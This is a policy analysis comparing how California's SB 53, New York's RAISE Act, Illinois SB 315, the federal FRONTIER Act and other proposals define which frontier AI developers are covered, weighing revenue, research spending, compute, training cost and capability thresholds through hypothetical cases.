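SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain that lawmakers added the cost condition to answer the common criticism that, as computing got cheaper, a fixed number of operations would eventually cover far more than the leading models.

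In his veto message, Newsom criticized the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He then set up a working group on frontier models, and Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out some of the recommendations in its June 2025 report.

The working group compared thresholds based on the developer (such as headcount or revenue), the cost of building the model, the model's properties (such as test results) and its impact (such as the number of users). It generally advised matching the threshold to the law's purpose. Revenue or headcount could make sense in a law to shield start-ups, while a law about misuse should base its threshold on what models can do. The group also wanted lawmakers to consider how early a developer can know whether it is covered, how simple the measure is and whether outsiders can check it.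 SB 53 now requires California's Department of Technology to consider the same three points in its yearly review.

The group was skeptical of ordinary company-level thresholds. They can miss small companies that build influential and risky models (the group cited DeepSeek) and cover large businesses that are only trying out AI. The group also thought training compute was a poor measure on its own, but a useful "initial filter" for finding developers that might deserve closer attention.

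SB 53 had only the 10^26 test when it reached an Assembly committee on July 16, 2025. The analysis for that hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), quoted the advice about an initial filter and announced a second condition, annual revenue above $100 million, to avoid burdening smaller start-ups. The working group had wanted a closer look at risk after the first filter, but the revenue condition exempts small developers from the law regardless of how dangerous their models are.

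The committee took the $100 million figure from Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), published nine days earlier. That proposal suggested two alternative thresholds, annual revenue of around $100 million or annual research or capital spending of around $1 billion. The amendment left out the spending threshold, so a lab that spent billions a year of investors' money on research and had no customers would have met Anthropic's test but not the committee's.

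The same amendments deleted a legislative finding that the 10^26 threshold "captures only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars". If the finding was correct, the threshold already excluded small start-ups, and the revenue test protected companies that could afford an enormous training run.

By September, lawmakers had raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, added affiliates' revenue to the developer's own, and divided the duties into two tiers. The table shows how these changes affected labs that have trained a frontier model and have no affiliates.

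| Lab's revenue last year | Bill before the July amendments | With the July amendments | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 million | All duties | No duties | Basic duties |
| $300 million | All duties | All duties | Basic duties |
| $800 million | All duties | All duties | Basic and heavier duties |

The change helped the lab with $300 million in revenue, but the lab with $80 million lost a complete exemption. Under the July amendments, the smaller lab wouldn't have had to report even a critical safety incident.

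In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the higher threshold among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wanted amendments. The committee gave no calculation to support $500 million over $300 million or $1 billion. The increase may have changed little so far, since none of the six companies examined earlier is known to be a frontier developer that earned between $100 million and $500 million in 2025.

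Lawmakers also removed the Attorney General's proposed role in updating the definition, which was part of the stronger version of SB 53. If he had found that less well-resourced developers could create substantial catastrophic risk, he would have had to send the Legislature a proposal, but only the Legislature could have added those developers to the definition.

### Why New York gave up its spending test

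New York first used spending on computing to decide which developers to cover. The first amended version of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing to train a frontier model and more than $100 million in total on training such models.

The version that passed in 2025, also published by the New York State Senate, moved a $100 million minimum into the definition of a frontier model and applied the $5 million figure only to models distilled from a frontier model. The separate $100 million total then mattered only for developers that had trained nothing but distilled models, because anyone who had trained an ordinary frontier model had already spent more than that. A lab whose distilled models cost $6 million each would have needed 17 of them to qualify.

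Unlike revenue, this test covered labs without customers. It also avoided revenue's yearly lag, because a developer qualified as soon as its total spending passed the threshold. It valued computing at average US cloud prices, so a company that owned its chips or got a discount from an investor could not report a lower cost.

But changes in market prices could change which models the test covered. The earlier estimate of $140 million for a run of 10^26 operations assumed that a chip rents for $2 an hour. If the price fell 28 percent, to below about $1.44 an hour, the same run would cost less than $100 million. The resulting model would then no longer be a frontier model under New York's definition, even though the model and its risks would be the same.

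The test also counted only the "final training run", as reasonably assessed by the developer. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* warns that developers can game a threshold if the rules let them leave out discarded branches of training, repeated computation or everything before the last end-to-end run. A lab that spent $90 million on failed attempts and $95 million on the successful one could have argued that it spent only $95 million.

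When Hochul signed the law in December 2025, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) contrasted New York's spending test with California's revenue test. The 2026 amendment replaced New York's spending test with a revenue test. Morrison Foerster says the change narrows the group of large developers and may make it easier for companies to comply in several states.

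The revenue test excludes labs with large training budgets and little revenue, but it covers some companies that the old test would have missed. A bank with $20 billion in revenue that trained a frontier model for $95 million would have had no duties under the original RAISE Act, but would be a large frontier developer under the current one.

### The case for revenue

The strongest practical argument for a revenue test is that compliance has a fixed cost. If the heavier duties cost $5 million a year, as in the earlier estimate, they take 1 percent of a $500 million company's revenue but 5 percent of a $100 million company's. *More on SB 53*, by the technology policy analyst Neil Chilson, opposes the revenue test but accepts that it has a practical case. Exempting smaller companies could stop the law from protecting today's leading labs against new competitors and encourage more companies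 to attempt very large training runs.

That argument will become stronger if training gets cheaper. Few small companies today can pay $140 million for a run of 10^26 operations. If the price fell by 30 percent a year, the same run would cost about $34 million after four years. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports a projection that the number of models above the compute threshold will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue test would keep many of those models' developers out of the heavier tier without any change to the law.

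Companies already calculate their revenue for investors, lenders and tax agencies. They don't all calculate training compute the same way, and many have no reason to separate the cost of one model from the rest of their research budget.

Revenue can also indicate risk. A company that earns $10 billion from its models probably has more users than one that earns $10 million, so a flaw in its safeguards could reach more people. The European Union's AI Act uses a similar idea, letting regulators consider whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users, according to the working group's report as quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But revenue is only loosely related to use. A free model with downloadable weights can reach millions of people and earn nothing, and a model that its developer uses only internally can still escape control.

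Revenue is a poor guide to whether a company can afford to comply. A lab that has raised $3 billion could easily pay $5 million a year for a safety framework, even with no sales. A company with $600 million in revenue and heavy losses might struggle to pay the same amount. Cash or spending would be a more direct measure of a company's ability to pay.

### Does a small company make a model safer?

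Chilson mainly objects that SB 53's revenue test is inconsistent with the law's own purpose. He argues that if the Legislature is worried about what a model can do, the danger is the same whether a large company or a small start-up trained it. He doesn't want to extend the heavier duties to start-ups, though, because he thinks the risks are small and SB 53's costs outweigh its benefits for companies of every size.

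The two tiers partly address this objection, because a start-up with a frontier model still has the basic duties. But it is exempt from the heavier duties, which do the most to prevent harm.

The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that the state may then need another law. Chilson reads this as a near-admission that the exemption is provisional, and he advises companies not to rely on it for long. The finding is a fair reason to start with large developers if smaller ones are far behind, but it doesn't justify exempting a lab whose model is already as capable as those of the largest companies.

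He also objects that counting company-wide revenue brings in companies outside AI. The 10^26 requirement mostly resolves this problem, because almost none of those companies has ever trained a model with that much compute.

For a company that did want to train one, the heavier duties would start with its first large run. If they cost $5 million a year and the run cost $140 million, they would add about 3.6 percent to the project's first-year cost. That might discourage an undecided company, but it seems unlikely to stop one with a good reason to build its own model. A supermarket chain that trains a model as powerful as an AI company's should also arguably have the same safety duties.

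Chilson also argues that thresholds distort growth and favor large buyers that get their models from smaller, exempt suppliers. The distortion is less of a problem for AI companies because they grow fast. The advantage for large buyers is more serious, because even a much lower revenue threshold would not cover a company that only licenses models from others.

### Would research spending work better?

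Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that laws on frontier AI should apply to companies rather than to individual models, because rules for each model could miss dangers that don't come from any one model. For example, a foreign government might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage a lab's security. A developer might also combine a powerful model that knows little about biological weapons with a weaker model that knows a lot.

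This supports SB 53's requirement that a framework cover a company's security and internal governance, but not the use of revenue. The sample law in their paper instead covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

A test based on research spending fits the risk better, because a lab that spends $1 billion on research is probably trying to build a leading model, whether or not it has customers. A lab would also know sooner whether it qualifies, because it can plan its research budget more reliably than its sales. Since planned spending counts, a new lab could qualify in its first year rather than the following January.

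A spending test would bring its own accounting disputes. Suppose a lab pays $1.2 billion at once for chips it expects to use for four years. Its accounts would probably spread the cost at $300 million a year, so whether it passed a $1 billion threshold would depend on whether the law counted the payment or the yearly expense. Someone would also have to divide the cost of a data center between research and serving customers, and decide whether a safety researcher's salary counts.

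Outsiders would have trouble checking how much a company spends on AI research, since private labs rarely publish their research budgets and public companies often report AI together with other research. State officials could at least ask for invoices from chip makers and cloud companies, which would give them an independent record of computing costs, the biggest expense.

A company could try to divide its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious because so few companies can claim to be at the frontier. Their reply is more convincing for spending than for revenue, because a lab that actually cut its spending would also do less research, while it could lower its revenue for a year by delaying a contract until January.

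### Compute, training cost and capability

One clear advantage of training compute is that a developer can usually estimate it before training starts, because it has to plan the number of chips and the length of the run. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why regulators found compute useful while larger training runs were the main source of progress. Big runs needed scarce chips and energy, which governments could track, and researchers could roughly predict a model's abilities from its training inputs.

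Other methods have weakened that link. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Models like it improve when they use more computing power on each question, which a count of training operations leaves out. Developers can also run dozens of small models together. SB 53 and the RAISE Act avoid part of this criticism because they count reinforcement learning and other later training, but neither counts the computing that a model uses to answer questions.

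Even the training total depends on which work is counted, and neither law settles that. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, restart a run after a failure, or try a technique that turns out to be useless. Counting all of this could put the developer past 10^26 operations long before its finished model reached that total, while counting none of it would let the developer leave out large parts of its work. States could also answer these questions differently, so the same model might be a frontier model in one state but not in another.

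Training cost has the same counting problems, and it also shifts as prices change. Its main benefit is that a fixed dollar threshold continues to leave out small developers as computing gets cheaper. This is also its main weakness, because a training method can fall below the threshold as it gets cheaper without becoming harmless.

Testing what a model can do comes closest to measuring its danger. If a model can help a beginner make a biological weapon, its developer's size and budget matter much less. Outsiders with enough access could repeat the tests. But a developer can't know the results before training the model, and experts disagree about which tests are reliable and which results should cause concern.

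Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that if a worrying test result brought new legal duties, developers would have a reason not to look for one. A law could reduce this problem by requiring every developer above a low compute threshold to test its models, and adding duties for models that failed. But that would put more work on small companies, which the revenue test was supposed to avoid.

The ratings below are judgments based on these arguments, not measurements.

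| Measure | Fit with risk | Early answer | Outside verification | Resistance to avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Weak | Good within a year, poor across January | Good for public companies, poor for private ones | Weak near the threshold |
| AI research spending | Moderate | Good, if planned spending counts | Poor for the public, better for officials with invoices | Moderate |
| Training compute | Moderate, and getting weaker | Good | Moderate, with chip and cloud records | Moderate, because of distillation and counting rules |
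| Training cost | Moderate, but changes with prices | Good | Moderate | Weak if only the final run counts |
| Model capability | Strong if the tests are good | Poor | Good with access to the model | Weak unless testing is compulsory |

### Tests in newer laws and proposals

Like California's law, Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, sets a $500 million revenue threshold and counts affiliates' revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A May version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), would have given a newly large developer at least 90 days before its duty to hire an outside auditor began, but no similar grace period for writing a framework.

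The May text also dealt with modified models. Chilson had warned that SB 53 might make a lab responsible for updating its transparency report after an unrelated company altered its model. The Illinois amendment provided that the original lab is not the developer of the altered version, and that the company that altered it is the developer only if it meets the definition itself. The amendment left unclear whether the original training run counts toward the second company's total.

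In Congress, an early draft of the Great American AI Act went further than the state laws by applying a revenue threshold even to ordinary frontier developers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Under that draft, a lab with plenty of capital but no revenue could have trained frontier models without any duties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online essay about the federal bills, called this the "Ilya loophole", an apparent reference to Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

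Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a revised approach, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026, as *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, announced. The version from that month has three tiers, which the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue.
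- A large frontier developer also has more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. It must publish a framework, register and undergo a yearly audit.
- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending. It must also hire a licensed outside organization to assess its safety measures continuously.

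The upper two tiers count affiliates and cover the previous 36 months, so a single unusual year would have less effect. *Congress moves at tech pace* says the drafters wrote the spending test to ignore accounting treatment, so the full $1.2 billion for chips in the earlier example would probably count when the lab paid for them. The essay estimates the top tier would contain about five companies.

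The essay says the bill closes the loophole, but it does so only for the basic duties. A lab with no revenue still can't reach the second tier, however much it spends, because that tier has both a spending and a revenue threshold. Such a lab with $3 billion in the bank at 4 percent would earn $360 million in interest over 36 months. That would easily pass the revenue threshold if interest counted as gross revenue; otherwise, the lab wouldn't need a framework or an audit.

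Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a test that would cover such a lab. It would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold, if they either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic is far above all of these figures, so it has an interest in a test that would extend its own duties to some competitors.

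Counting only revenue from AI would answer Chilson's complaint about companies outside AI, but it would be hard to apply to a company like Google. Gemini subscriptions are clearly AI revenue, but it is much less clear how much of an advertisement's price counts if an AI model helped choose who saw it. Anthropic would also adjust the $500 million for inflation, which neither state does. At 3 percent inflation, $500 million in 2036 would be worth about $372 million in 2026 dollars.

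### How the tests would treat four developers

Suppose that four developers, none of which has affiliates, have kept up the following spending for three years:

- A start-up has no revenue. It spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research and trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations for $400 million.
- A retailer has $50 billion in annual sales, none from AI. It spends $200 million a year on AI research and trained a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations for $95 million.
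- An AI company earns $800 million a year from its models. It spends $2 billion a year on research and trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations for $700 million.
- A small lab earns $30 million a year and spends $100 million on research. It distilled a larger company's frontier model into one that took 5 × 10^25 operations and $70 million to train, and that can help a beginner make a biological weapon.

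The table shows which of them would have the main duties under each test. For the FRONTIER Act, these are the second-tier duties.

| Test | Start-up | Retailer | AI company | Small lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, the current RAISE Act and SB 315 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Original RAISE Act | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's 2026 proposal | Yes | No | Yes | No |
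| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | No | No | Yes | No |

The start-up is the best argument for changing the states' test. It has trained a larger model than the retailer and spends more than seven times as much on research, yet only the retailer has to publish a framework. California and New York could fix this by keeping the $500 million revenue test and adding an alternative, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Meeting either test would have to be enough, because if both were required, a company could still avoid the heavier duties by having no sales. Lawmakers would need to define research spending carefully, but disputes over the definition would affect only companies below the revenue threshold.

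None of the five tests covers the small lab, although its model is the one known to be dangerous. Even Anthropic's lower compute threshold leaves the lab out, because it earns and spends too little. A law would need a capability test to cover it, or at least a requirement that smaller developers test their models and report the results. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal official could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, which would only exempt more developers.
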